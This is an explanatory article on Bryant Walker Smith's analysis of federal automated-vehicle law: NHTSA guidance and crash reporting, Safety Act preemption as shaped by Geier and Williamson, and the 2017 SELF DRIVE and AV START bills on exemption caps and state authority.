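# Bryant Walker Smith on NHTSA Automated Vehicle Policy and Federal Preemption Bills

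## Who Bryant Walker Smith is and how US law divides authority over vehicles

An automated vehicle is a motor vehicle with an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that together do all the driving while no human watches the road. A car that steers and brakes but still needs an attentive human has only driver assistance and is not an automated vehicle. Automated vehicles already carry paying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and other American cities. Congress has never passed a statute written for them, apart from some minor funding provisions. Federal and state officials instead apply laws written for ordinary cars, plus some newer state laws, and they disagree with the industry and with each other about who should make the rules.

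Bryant Walker Smith, an associate professor of law and (by courtesy) engineering at the University of South Carolina, has written about the law of automated driving since 2012, when he published a long paper on whether anyone could lawfully sell and use automated vehicles in the United States. In *Publications*, Smith summarizes the paper's answer as "probably legal". He now says more firmly that existing federal law both permits and regulates automated driving. He wants the federal regulator to do more, with better resources, and he wants Congress to leave state and local authority in place.

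Smith worked as a transportation engineer before he became a lawyer. He is an affiliate scholar at a Stanford law school center, and according to his profile there, Stanford CIS's *Bryant Walker Smith*, he coauthored the levels of driving automation. This 0-to-5 scale, published by the engineering body SAE International, separates driver assistance (Level 2 and below) from automated driving (Level 3 and up). He also drafted a model state law on automated driving for the Uniform Law Commission, which writes statutes for states to adopt. He was vice-chair of the US Department of Transportation's Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee, which issued recommendations on automated driving in late 2024. In February 2026 he testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. The other witnesses came from Tesla, Waymo and the industry's trade association, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's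 *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*.

Smith discloses that he formally consults for the State of California and has served as its expert witness. California closely regulates automated vehicles through a permit system, and a federal law that displaced state authority could eliminate much of that system. Smith's interest is a reason to check his reading of the statutes against their text, which is mostly possible.

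### What NHTSA controls and what the states control

Federal authority over vehicle safety is based on the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Safety Act), which gave the US Department of Transportation (US DOT) powers that it exercises through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA can write safety standards for new vehicles and equipment, investigate, and seek recalls.

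The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (federal safety standards) set how particular features of a new vehicle, such as its brakes, lights and seat belts, must perform. The manufacturer certifies that a vehicle meets the standards and then sells it, without NHTSA first inspecting or approving the model. In Europe, authorities check compliance before a vehicle reaches the market. In *Regulating Robotaxis*, a 2026 article, Smith and Matthew Wansley of Cardozo School of Law write that this contrast is real but often overstated. Because the US relies on self-certification, a company that installs an automated driving system in an otherwise ordinary, compliant car can certify that car itself and deploy it without special federal permission.

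Some standards assume a human driver, so a vehicle with a more unusual design, such as one without the usual controls or mirrors, may not meet them. Its manufacturer can ask NHTSA for an exemption, which lets the company sell or use a limited number of vehicles that don't meet a standard. The general cap is 2,500 new vehicles per manufacturer per year. Several bills would have raised that cap, and NHTSA can also change the standard itself.

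Manufacturers still have duties after they certify a vehicle. Smith explained in *Here's Where Federal Automated Driving Law Stands* (November 2024) that an automaker must recall a vehicle whose design or manufacture poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if the vehicle met every federal standard. In a typical recall of an automated driving system, NHTSA opens an investigation, the company hands over data, the two negotiate, and the company declares a defect and changes its software, sometimes over the air. In 2024, Waymo issued two recalls over mistakes that no federal standard covered, the first after its software drove into a pickup truck hanging off a tow truck and the second after one of its vehicles hit a telephone pole.

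States regulate vehicles once they are in use. They license drivers, write the rules of the road, register and inspect vehicles, and require insurance. Their courts hear most lawsuits over crashes. States have applied these powers to automated vehicles quite differently. In Arizona, a company gives the state a plan for dealing with police and a written statement that its vehicles comply with federal standards, state registration and insurance rules, and traffic law. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Applicants must show that they could pay a five-million-dollar judgment, and the department can suspend a permit if it decides the vehicles are unsafe.

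It used that power in October 2023, after a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise told regulators about the first collisions but left out the dragging. When the department learned about the dragging, it suspended Cruise's deployment permit. Federal authorities later fined the company. In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026), Smith says that NHTSA keeps some oversight of older vehicles through its power over defects, but it is the states that can order unsafe vehicles and drivers off the road.

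Automation blurs this line. Under current law, a car does not become defective because its owner lets the tires go bald or a passenger leaves a belt unbuckled, which are matters for the state and the driver. But if a car should not be driven in that condition, an automated driving system that drives it anyway could itself be defective, and NHTSA oversees defects. Smith expects this to widen the agency's oversight dramatically. He also calls NHTSA a tiny agency whose mandate is already impossible.

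### Preemption in the text of the Safety Act

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law preempts, or prevails over, a state or local law that conflicts with it. Preemption is express when Congress spells out what states may not do and implied when a court infers it. A court may infer it because federal law is so comprehensive that Congress evidently meant to occupy the field. It may also do so because obeying both laws is impossible, as it would be if a state penalized automakers for installing the windshield retention that NHTSA requires. The third ground, which causes most of the difficulty, is that the state law would frustrate the federal law's purpose even though obeying both is possible.

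Under the Safety Act's express preemption clause, when a federal safety standard is in effect, a state may keep its own standard for the "same aspect of performance" only if the two are identical. The same section of the U.S. Code, *Relationship to other laws*, lets a state require more of vehicles it buys for its own use. It also contains a savings clause, a provision that states what federal law does not displace. Under that clause, meeting a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law," the judge-made law under which injured people sue.

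Brakes are an example of how the two clauses are supposed to work together. NHTSA has a brake standard, so a state legislature cannot enact a different one. But someone hurt in a car without antilock brakes can argue to a jury that a careful manufacturer would have installed them, because the federal standard is only a minimum.

A run of jury verdicts can constrain an automaker's designs about as effectively as a statute can, and juries in different states may disagree. The House committee that reported the bill in 1966 wanted a single set of criteria to guide the public and the industry, but Congress still preserved the lawsuits. The statute doesn't specify which goal should prevail when the two conflict, so the Supreme Court has had to decide case by case.

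### Geier and Williamson

In 1992 Alexis Geier was driving a 1987 Honda Accord when it hit a tree. She was wearing her seat belt but was still seriously injured. The car had no airbag. She and her parents sued Honda under District of Columbia law, arguing that the company should have installed one.

Honda had complied with federal safety standard 208. US DOT's 1984 version of the standard required automakers to put passive restraints, which work without any action by the occupant, in some of their 1987 cars, starting with 10 percent. Automakers could choose among airbags, automatic seat belts and other devices. Courts in New York, Ohio, Arizona, Indiana and New Hampshire had allowed suits like Geier's. Every federal appeals court to consider the question had barred them, though not all for the same reason.

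The Supreme Court barred Geier's suit in 2000, by five votes to four. In the majority opinion in *Geier v. American Honda*, reproduced on FindLaw, Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that the express preemption clause did not bar the suit, because reading it to cover jury verdicts would leave the savings clause with almost no effect. But the savings clause, he concluded, still allowed implied preemption. It only prevented a manufacturer from arguing that compliance was automatically a complete defense. The case therefore depended on whether a verdict for Geier would interfere with what US DOT had been trying to do.

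Breyer concluded that it would, because US DOT had wanted a mixture of devices to be introduced gradually. An earlier device that stopped a car from starting until the occupants buckled up had infuriated the public, and Congress had intervened against it. Officials feared the same reaction to compulsory airbags. Airbags were also expensive, owners might not replace them after a crash, and they could injure children sitting out of position. A variety of systems would produce data on which worked best and allow time to develop something cheaper and safer. A duty to install airbags in cars like Geier's would have conflicted with these aims. The federal government's lawyers made the same argument to the Court, and the majority gave their view some weight.

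The later case has similar facts. In 2002 another vehicle struck the Williamson family's 1993 Mazda minivan head-on. Delbert and Alexa Williamson were wearing lap-and-shoulder belts and survived. Thanh Williamson, whose rear aisle seat had only a lap belt, died. The family sued, arguing that Mazda should have put a lap-and-shoulder belt in that seat too. Mazda had also complied with standard 208, whose 1989 version let manufacturers install either kind of belt in rear inner seats.

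In *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc* (2011), the Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. No justice dissented, and Breyer again wrote the opinion. As in *Geier*, a verdict for the family would restrict a choice that US DOT had given manufacturers, but the department had given this one for a different reason. In 1989 it believed that lap-and-shoulder belts were safer, did not worry that people would reject them, and did not seek a mixture of belts. It mainly thought that requiring them in inner seats would cost too much for the benefit, and it could see the cost falling. Breyer observed that many, perhaps most, safety rules involve some judgment of that kind. If the judgment alone were enough to bar lawsuits, every federal minimum would become a maximum, and the savings clause would mean very little. The government's lawyers also switched sides, telling the Court that the standard did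 not bar the suit.

So a federal standard that gives manufacturers a choice among options blocks an injury suit only when the regulator needed them to have that choice to achieve a safety goal. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately to make this explicit, because lower courts had been reading *Geier* to mean that any such choice blocks a suit.

Smith calls the two decisions "notoriously incongruent." That seems a little strong, since the Court did give a rule that accounts for both. He has a better case for his practical point that nobody could have worked out the answer from the wording of standard 208, which offered manufacturers options in both cases. A federal appeals court and state courts in California, Indiana and Massachusetts had all ruled that *Geier* barred seat-belt suits like the Williamsons', and all turned out to be wrong. Justice Clarence Thomas, who had dissented in *Geier*,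 agreed with the result in *Williamson* but complained that only the majority's "psychoanalysis" of the regulators separated the cases. He would have simply applied the savings clause as written.

Getting this far took 45 years from the passage of the Safety Act. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, Smith (2026) described the two cases to senators as a warning about the much longer preemption language in the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill then before the House. He argued that if a couple of plain sentences could produce decades of litigation, a sprawling text would produce more.

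### No federal standard for how a system drives

The express preemption clause applies only where NHTSA has a standard in effect. Smith pointed out in 2024 that no federal safety standard explicitly states how an automated driving system must perform. Some standards cover things these systems use or affect, such as brakes, lights, and occupant protection. But states have more room to regulate the driving itself, because there is no federal standard that their rules must be identical to.

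Since then, NHTSA's work on the standards has mostly concerned hardware, and none of the proposals described here would regulate how an automated system drives. In March 2026, NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) proposed dropping the gear-position display requirement for automated vehicles without manual controls. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* then announced a plan to stop requiring a manual brake pedal in vehicles that only an automated driving system will drive. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, reported that in October the agency proposed further equipment specifications for such vehicles, including cyan lights.

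Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the administration is working on safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. Such a standard would regulate both vehicle performance, which is a federal responsibility, and driving, which states have always governed. Smith thinks it could arguably preempt some state rules on automated vehicles whether or not NHTSA meant it to. A longstanding executive order directs agencies to consult state and local officials early in any such rulemaking and to prepare a statement of its effect on federalism. Injury suits would raise the *Geier* question again, and the answer would depend a good deal on the reasons NHTSA gave when it wrote the standard.

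## Federal guidance since 2016 and the crash-reporting order

Without a binding standard for how an automated system drives, NHTSA has relied on voluntary guidance and, since 2021, on a mandatory crash-reporting order. The guidance began in September 2016 with the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016). Its four parts were performance guidance for developers, a model policy for states, an explanation of NHTSA's existing powers, and a list of new powers the agency might want.

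### The 2016 policy

The performance guidance covered 15 areas. Some, such as cybersecurity, crashworthiness and data recording, concerned the whole vehicle. Others concerned the roads, speeds and weather a particular automated function was meant for, how it detected and responded to its surroundings, and how it reached a safe state after a failure. The department wanted each developer to send NHTSA a letter, called a safety assessment, at least four months before testing a new feature on public roads. For each area, the developer would state that it met the guidance, that it did not, or that the area did not apply, and a company official would sign each answer. A significant software update would need a new letter. All of this was voluntary, though the department said it might make the letter compulsory later.

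In the model state policy, the department left the states their traditional responsibilities. It suggested a procedure for approving road tests, with a lead agency, a permit for each vehicle and proof that the company could pay five million dollars in damages, the same sum California requires. But it "strongly encourages" states to let US DOT alone regulate how the vehicles perform. It also predicted that, as equipment took over the driving, its own work would come to resemble "licensing" the nonhuman driver. This was a fairly large claim for a document about cooperation, because states have always been the ones to license drivers.

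Some of the possible powers on the list would require Congress to act, including approving automated vehicles before sale, ordering a company to stop an imminently dangerous practice, and exempting more vehicles from the safety standards. NHTSA believed it could already regulate software updates after sale, require companies to report crashes, and vary its test procedures so that a company couldn't program a car to brake at the spots where a dummy pedestrian always appeared. The department didn't argue for or against any of these powers.

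Smith wrote *US Department of Transportation's Automated Driving Guidance* after the department announced the policy but before it released the full text. He pointed out that the guidance would bind neither states nor developers, though he expected few developers to depart from it. He thought it could gain force if states wrote it into their laws, if NHTSA considered it when deciding on exemptions or enforcement, or if courts used it to work out how a reasonable developer should act.

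The department wrote that it did not intend states to codify its voluntary guidance, but the full text of the policy made it quite likely that they would. Under the model procedure, a company applying for a test permit would state that its vehicles followed the guidance, and the state could suspend permission if the company broke its own compliance plan. Any state that copied this procedure would have made following the guidance a condition of testing.

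Smith was especially pleased with the safety assessment. NHTSA had limited resources and the technology was changing quickly, so the agency could not answer every question itself, but it could put the important ones to developers. Developers, who had the engineers and the data, would have to explain what they were doing, why they thought it was safe, and why anyone should believe them. Smith calls such an account a public safety case, and he had recommended it several times before.

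Earlier in 2016 NHTSA had told Google that an automated driving system could count as the "driver" under the federal safety standards. Smith also pointed out that NHTSA was interpreting its own standards and had no power to change how states define drivers or what duties they give them, correcting some people's belief that software was now legally a driver everywhere. NHTSA might one day require software that generally obeys speed limits, for example, but the states would still set the limits.

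### From AV 2.0 to the framework of 2025

The Trump administration replaced the policy a year later with the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, or AV 2.0. The new guidance cut the 15 areas to 12 by dropping privacy, registration and certification, and ethics. In *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute welcomed all three cuts, arguing that privacy belongs to the Federal Trade Commission, registration belongs to the states, and nobody agrees on an ethical framework for these systems.

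AV 2.0 also made a less obvious change to what companies would report in their assessments. Under the 2016 policy, a company would have stated whether it met the guidance in each area. Under AV 2.0, it could state only that it had considered the area during development. The department encouraged companies to publish their assessments, which suited Smith's idea of a public account, but a company could publish one without explaining why it believed its system was safe, or publish nothing. The department acknowledged that it had no mechanism to compel an assessment and that companies need not delay testing to write one. The bills Congress took up in 2017 would have made safety reports compulsory. The self-assessment has lasted, at least on paper, and in a 2025 Federal Register notice NHTSA asked for three more years of approval to collect it.

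The U.S. Department of Transportation published *Preparing for the Future of Transportation* (AV 3.0) in October 2018. It built on AV 2.0 and extended the discussion to trucks, buses and roads. The department repeated its preference for voluntary guidance over rules that "could stifle innovation" and for self-certification over government approval of each model. It promised to interpret "driver" and "operator" in its own regulations as including automated systems, where the law allowed. Smith's 2016 correction applies here too, since those are federal regulations. The department also said it would propose exceptions to standards that matter only when a human is driving.

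The White House and US DOT jointly issued AV 4.0, *Ensuring American Leadership in Automated Vehicle Technologies* (National Science & Technology Council and U.S. Department of Transportation, 2020). It set out ten principles for 38 federal bodies, and much of the rest is a catalog of federal research and resources. Under one principle, the government promised to enforce existing law against companies that deceive the public about what their vehicles can do.

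During these years NHTSA also began work on an overarching rule for automated vehicles, but Smith recounts that the Biden administration did not pursue it. In late December 2024, weeks before leaving office, that administration proposed a different rule, AV STEP. It would let companies volunteer for closer federal review of their vehicles and safety processes, and would give participants a new route to exemptions. The next administration announced its own framework in April 2025. Its stated priorities were the safety of vehicles already on the road, fewer regulatory barriers, and commercial deployment.

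### Trustworthiness as a proxy for safety

Ten years after the first policy, Smith was still asking developers for the same three explanations in nearly the same words, but he now used them to support a much larger claim. He testified to senators in February 2026 that the best proxy for the safety of automated vehicles is the trustworthiness of the companies that develop and deploy them.

Smith argues that the driver of an automated vehicle is the company, which acts through its software and through the employees who assist vehicles remotely. A vehicle is therefore only as safe as the company behind it. Ideally regulators would measure safety directly, but Smith wrote in his answers to senators that this takes "literally millions of miles of real-world experience" for any given system, and regulators need some way to predict how it will perform. They can examine the company's integrity early.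 In his view, a trustworthy company sells only what it believes to be safe, is candid about limits and failures, supervises its vehicles for as long as they are on the road, and remedies the harm when they hurt someone. Its safety case is a "living document" that it keeps updating and that outsiders can critique.

A regulator could check some of this by comparing a company's account of a crash with the video and the vehicle's logs. It could also check whether the company revised its safety case after a failure, and whether it forces injured customers into private arbitration, which Smith considers a betrayal of trust. But none of these checks produces a score, and Smith's testimony gives no threshold below which a company should lose permission to operate. A regulator that took a fleet off the road for lack of integrity would probably have to defend the decision in court, and would want a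 firmer basis for it.

An honest company can also miss a risk. In December 2025 a power outage knocked out traffic signals in part of San Francisco, and Waymo's vehicles contributed to gridlock because its remote staff could not keep up with their requests for help. Smith credited Waymo for explaining publicly what had happened and what it was changing. But US DOT's Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee had warned a year earlier about automated vehicles struggling at dead signals during an outage, and Smith thought Waymo had lacked imagination. He was also troubled that Waymo's vehicles had killed a cat and then a dog in circumstances suggesting that they still could not sense what was underneath them, years after Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian.

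Smith would count this against Waymo's trustworthiness, because he expects a company to learn broadly from each failure, including other companies' failures. That seems a reasonable way to describe a good company. But the reason for using trustworthiness as a proxy was that it is easy to assess, and it becomes harder to assess in advance as he includes more competence in it.

The main alternative is to measure results, which has become more practical for the largest operator. Smith and Wansley put the leading robotaxi company at more than 400,000 trips a week. If the average trip were three miles, that would be 1.2 million miles a week, enough to learn a good deal about ordinary crashes and injuries within months. Death rates are harder to measure, because Americans die in traffic a little more than once per 100 million miles of driving, and a fleet of that size would need more than a year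 and a half to drive that far. Smith's proxy is more useful for a new company, which has no such record, and for a company that has just rewritten its software, because its record may no longer apply.

Another option is government approval before sale. In 2016 the U.S. Department of Transportation studied how the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft and noted that aviation regulators deal with only a few manufacturers and rarely see an entirely new airliner, while carmakers release models every year. NHTSA also had no objective tests for most of what an automated system does. It would have had to rely on engineering judgment at first, so it would still have had to decide whether to believe a company's evidence.

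A third approach is to say how safe is safe enough. Consumer Reports asked, in its *CU comments to NHTSA on the 2017 guidance for automated driving systems*, for a clear expectation that automated vehicles significantly improve on ordinary ones, because it considered matching them too low a bar. This is compatible with Smith's approach and would fill a gap in it. The trustworthy company he describes explains why it believes its system is "reasonably safe" but largely decides for itself what that means.

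### The standing general order

The standing general order requires companies to give NHTSA certain facts, whether or not the companies are trustworthy. Its legal basis is the Safety Act, which lets the agency demand records and reports that help it find defects and check compliance. US DOT noted in 2016 that this power covered crash reports, and NHTSA first used it to require them in 2021. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency wanted to know whether companies were meeting their duty to keep vehicles free of dangerous defects. The agency's earlier sources of crash notices had been limited and inconsistent.

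In November 2024 Smith called the order the "centerpiece" of NHTSA's approach to automated vehicles. A reporting requirement can have that role because NHTSA, as Smith and Wansley observe, finds it easier to investigate and seek recalls than to write rules, and crash reports help it decide where to investigate.

The order applies to about 100 named manufacturers, developers and operators, not to individual owners or independent dealers. It covers both automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. For both, the company must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, set off an air bag, or involved a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Because of the 30-second window, a company can't leave out a crash on the grounds that the system handed back control just before impact.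 For automated driving systems, the company must also report crashes that led to a tow or to property damage above a threshold.

NHTSA amended the order later in 2021, again in 2023, and more substantially in April 2025, effective June 16. Companies originally had one day after learning of a serious crash to report it. The 2025 amendment gives them five days, and they report less severe crashes monthly. NHTSA also added the property-damage threshold, stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they had different information, and dropped monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. A company now updates a report only when it receives new information, and it has no duty to look for more.

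These changes responded to a complaint that the order was burdensome. Project 2025, the conservative policy agenda written for the next Republican administration, had gone further, calling the order a "compulsory and antagonistic approach" to collecting data. Some of the paperwork NHTSA dropped was useless. The damage threshold is harder to judge. It spares companies from reporting scrapes, but the software error that causes a scrape can later cause a serious injury.

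There is a good case for collecting more data. Gridlock like San Francisco's goes unreported unless someone crashes. In 2016 the department wanted developers to record and share near misses too, including those in which a system correctly avoided someone else's mistake. In 2024 the advisory committee recommended recording incidents in conventional driving to the same standard as those in automated driving, though it recognized that this might not be politically possible. It also made more specific recommendations on automated driving data, which Smith supports. He argues that safety data are credible only if they include failures and other people can obtain and verify them.

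### What the crash reports can show

Most of the driver-assistance reports have come from Tesla. Smith attributed this at least partly to Tesla's advanced telematics, the equipment that sends data from the car back to the company, and he repeated a rumor that some competitors preferred not to find out about their crashes. NHTSA similarly warns that telematics can affect how many crashes a company reports. For example, if two automakers each had 100 reportable crashes, and one learned of 95 through automatic data transmission while the other learned of 20 from owner complaints, the first would look almost five times as dangerous.

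Automated fleets generally record their crashes well, but companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. If company A reports 40 crashes and company B reports 10, but A drove 20 million miles and B drove 2 million, then A had two crashes per million miles and B had five, so A has the better record despite reporting more crashes. Even these rates could be misleading if A drove mostly on quiet suburban streets and B drove downtown at night.

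The published files also have gaps. A company can claim confidentiality for the software version, the crash narrative, and whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for. NHTSA withholds that information while it considers the claim, though these details are among the first an outsider would want to know. NHTSA itself can see them and ask for more, so the order is more useful for finding crashes to investigate than for letting the public compare companies.

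Crash reporting works only if the reports are true. Cruise hid the dragging of the San Francisco pedestrian in 2023 partly by quickly showing regulators and some journalists a genuine video to establish that a human driver had hit her first. Its written report to NHTSA under the standing general order also left out the dragging, and the $500,000 federal fine was for submitting a false report to influence an investigation.

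Smith compares this case with a fatal crash in 2019, when a driver relying on Tesla's driver assistance ran a stop sign and hit two people. Tesla insisted for years it did not have key data from the car. After an independent expert recovered the data from a module in the vehicle, Tesla acknowledged that it also had a copy on its servers. A jury's verdict against the company included $200 million in punitive damages. In both cases, the truth came out because somebody could check the company's account against another record. The two cases are the best evidence for Smith's emphasis on trustworthiness, but they also show how hard it is to recognize an untrustworthy company before it is caught.

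NHTSA has few people to do that checking. Smith told senators that its entire staff is about the size of the workforce at one Amazon warehouse, and that the workers at a single McDonald's would easily outnumber its automated driving team. For years the agency had routinely missed deadlines that Congress set for safety standards. It had no Senate-confirmed administrator during the first Trump administration and had one for only a year under Biden. Smith wants it to hire specialists in particular technologies and "hackers" in the broad sense, people who can take a system apart and ask whether a company's conclusions follow from its premises. US DOT observed in 2016 that private companies were competing for the same experts and that NHTSA might need special hiring powers to attract them. Instead, the second Trump administration's workforce cuts in 2025 reached the automated driving team. Smith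 called the cuts "inexplicable" and said they had devastated the team's expertise and morale. He also expects them to make future recruitment harder.

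## The 2017 bills: exemptions, safety reports and state authority

A year after the first federal policy, Congress tried to pass a law on automated vehicles. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 3388) by voice vote in September 2017, over complaints from state and local officials that it would limit their power to protect the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House passes bill to help self-driving cars hit the road sooner* (2017). A Senate committee approved the AV START Act (S. 1885) the next month, but the full Senate never voted on it. Both bills would have let NHTSA exempt far more automated vehicles from the federal safety standards, required companies to report on safety, and restricted state regulation.

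Smith argued in *Congress's automated driving bills are both more and less than they seem* that existing law mattered at least as much as the bills. He counted at least seven ways a developer could conceivably deploy automated vehicles under existing law.

### Seven ways to deploy under existing law

Four of the seven options end with the company certifying its own vehicles. A developer can design to the strictest reading of the standards, keeping a steering wheel and pedals even if nobody will use them. It can ask NHTSA to interpret the standards more generously, or petition the agency to change them, which takes years but leaves less doubt. It can also lobby Congress to make the change by statute.

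Smith wrote that neither bill would do the last of these, though the Senate bill came fairly close. Under the U.S. Senate's *AV START Act* (2017), a federal research center would list every provision that assumed a human driver and propose a substitute where it could. If NHTSA did not finish a rule within a year, the proposed changes would take effect automatically.

The other three ways do not require a vehicle to meet every standard. One is to apply for an exemption. Another is to use an exception for vehicles on the road "solely for purposes of testing or evaluation." Only established automakers qualify for that exception, but Smith pointed out that a newcomer could partner with or buy one, and that a company willing to lose money could keep describing a large service as a test for years. Both bills would have opened the exception to newcomers.

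Finally, Smith thought a developer might ignore the standards. The Safety Act prohibits a company from selling a noncomplying vehicle, manufacturing it for sale, importing it, or introducing it into interstate commerce. A company that builds its own robotaxis, sells only rides in them, and keeps them within one state arguably does none of these things.

This is Smith's interpretation, and he cites no court or NHTSA decision that adopts it. The wording supports him fairly well, but the gap is narrower than it seems. The company would probably have to build the vehicles in the state where it used them, since shipping them from another state would seem to introduce them into interstate commerce. If it bought ordinary certified cars and removed the mirrors, it could violate a separate rule against disabling required equipment.

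NTEA, the trade association for work trucks, also differs from Smith, telling its members in *Who is Exempt From Vehicle Safety Certification?* (2026) that a fleet that completes new vehicles for its own use is a manufacturer and must certify them. NTEA doesn't discuss Smith's argument, and its typical case is a truck body installed on somebody else's chassis, so this is better evidence of industry practice than of what a court would decide.

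State law is a bigger practical obstacle. Smith and Wansley note that California requires automated vehicles to comply with the federal standards unless NHTSA has exempted them, and that Arizona requires companies to state that their vehicles comply. A company relying on the gap would therefore have trouble operating in the first two states with commercial robotaxis.

### Why a higher exemption cap might not weaken oversight

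The House bill would have raised the cap on exemptions from 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer per year to 25,000 in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 after that. The Senate bill started with similar numbers, but the committee cut them to 15,000, 40,000 and 80,000. Some critics said the higher caps would let manufacturers deploy tens of thousands of automated vehicles without prior approval.

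Smith thought this was nearly backwards. Companies could already deploy that many vehicles without approval by designing them to meet the standards, and perhaps by calling the deployment a test. Only a company seeking an exemption must persuade NHTSA before deployment that its vehicle or feature is safe enough. If a higher cap led more companies to apply, NHTSA would review more vehicles in advance.

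Smith is right about how the law works, but the critics could have made a better argument, that a cap limits the damage if NHTSA makes a mistake. The agency might approve a design after seeing data from a few hundred test vehicles, and a flaw that appears once in ten million miles could easily be missing from those data. Before anyone noticed the flaw, it would hurt fewer people with 2,500 vehicles on the road than with 100,000. The Senate bill would also have given NHTSA only 180 days to decide each application, a short time for an agency with so few specialists.

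Five Democratic senators who opposed the Senate bill wanted the cap to apply to each company rather than each model. The House bill set a total for each manufacturer, but the Senate committee's text limited the number of vehicles under "the exemption," so a company with several exempted models might have claimed a separate cap for each.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Debunking the Dilatory Objections to the AV START Act* replied that the bill left the test for an exemption unchanged, so an exempted vehicle would still have to be at least as safe overall as an ordinary one. It also said that new safety standards take about a decade, and that a low cap would keep safer vehicles off the road in the meantime. This is a good reason to raise the cap by some amount, but it doesn't establish that NHTSA could judge safety well enough to justify a particular number.

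### An example with 10,000 vehicles

At 2,500 a year, a company would need four years to deploy 10,000 driverless vehicles without mirrors or steering wheels. It would also need at least one renewal, because this kind of exemption lasts no more than two years.

Under the House bill, NHTSA could have exempted all 10,000 vehicles in the first year if it found them safe enough. The bill, printed in the Congressional Record as the *Safely Ensuring Lives Future Deployment and Research in Vehicle Evolution Act* (2017), would have delayed some exemptions from crash-protection standards until NHTSA had written new rules. But the delay would not have applied to vehicles without steering controls if they protected a person in the front left seat as well as an ordinary car would.

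If NHTSA instead changed the standards so that driverless vehicles no longer needed mirrors or steering wheels, the company could certify all 10,000 itself. No cap would apply, and NHTSA would not review the vehicles first.

Smith (2017), in *Model Federal Automated Driving Law*, proposed a statute that would achieve much the same result. His draft would automatically exempt a vehicle designed only for automated operation from any existing provision on equipment that only a human driver needs. The mirrors and steering wheels would presumably qualify, so the company could deploy all 10,000 without applying to anyone. It would still have to protect its passengers in a crash, but a delivery vehicle not meant to carry people would be exempt from the occupant-protection provisions too.

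For other departures from the standards, Smith's model would let NHTSA exempt an unlimited number of vehicles for up to five years if they were at least as safe overall as other vehicles. It would also let NHTSA write standards with tests that are not exactly repeatable, which would be useful for judging how software responds to traffic.

For mirrors and steering wheels, the model drops the prior approval that Smith valued in the exemption process. That seems sensible, since a computer with cameras doesn't need a mirror. But under self-certification, the manufacturer would be the first to decide which equipment only a human driver needs. The model has no preemption clause, so states would still have their current authority if the manufacturer got it wrong.

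### How NHTSA has used its powers

NHTSA has tried most of these approaches, usually slowly. Google asked it to interpret the standards generously for a car with no human driver, and NHTSA (2016) gave a mixed answer. The agency explained that many standards require a device to be at or near the driver's seat, and that its usual tests might not work on such a car. It also suggested that a company could not validly certify a vehicle if NHTSA's own procedures could not check its compliance. NHTSA (2020) withdrew that statement, observing that the agency had made it "without substantive discussion."

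Changing the standards took longer. Smith (2021), in *Tracking NHTSA's "Driverless Vehicle" Rule*, followed a rule on occupant protection that NHTSA proposed in March 2020 and announced as final on January 14, 2021. Six days later the new Biden administration froze pending regulations, and by February NHTSA's press release was no longer on its website. The agency eventually issued a similar rule, but it did not resolve the question of mirrors.

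In 2016 NHTSA promised to decide simple exemption requests within six months, but Smith recounts that manufacturers then sent it complex ones. NHTSA eventually granted Nuro's request but left those from GM and Ford undecided until both companies withdrew them. GM withdrew its request shortly after Cruise misled the public about its San Francisco crash. Zoox, which builds a robotaxi with no manual controls, didn't wait for an exemption and certified that its vehicle already met every standard, though NHTSA seemed skeptical.

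NHTSA began moving faster in 2025. In June it promised to speed up its decisions, and in August it gave Zoox an exemption for demonstrations. On July 30, 2026, it granted Zoox a commercial exemption, its first for a passenger vehicle without manual controls, after finding that the vehicle would be as safe as one that complied. The law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* (2026) describes the conditions. Zoox must have trained remote assistants available at all times, keep its vehicles off the road in bad weather, and report monthly on events such as lane departures and traffic citations. NHTSA can suspend or revoke permission, and Zoox must be able to stop the whole fleet if the agency identifies an imminent danger.

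These conditions are good evidence for Smith's argument about the cap, because a company that put similar software in an ordinary compliant car would not have to accept them. In 2026, NHTSA changed its rules so that a company can seek an exemption for vehicles it has already built, which should bring in more applicants.

But NHTSA plans to amend most of the provisions that Zoox's vehicle did not meet. Once it does, another company could build a similar vehicle, certify it, and avoid the conditions. To keep comparable requirements, NHTSA would have to put them into a new standard, and it has said it wants Zoox's data partly to help develop one.

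### Safety reports and trucks

Both bills would have made some version of the voluntary safety assessment mandatory. The Senate bill required a report when testing began, another at least 90 days before sale, and annual updates. The reports would cover nine subjects, including cybersecurity, crash protection and how the system accounted for traffic laws. The House bill left the details to a later rule and required the 2016 policy's assessment letters until then.

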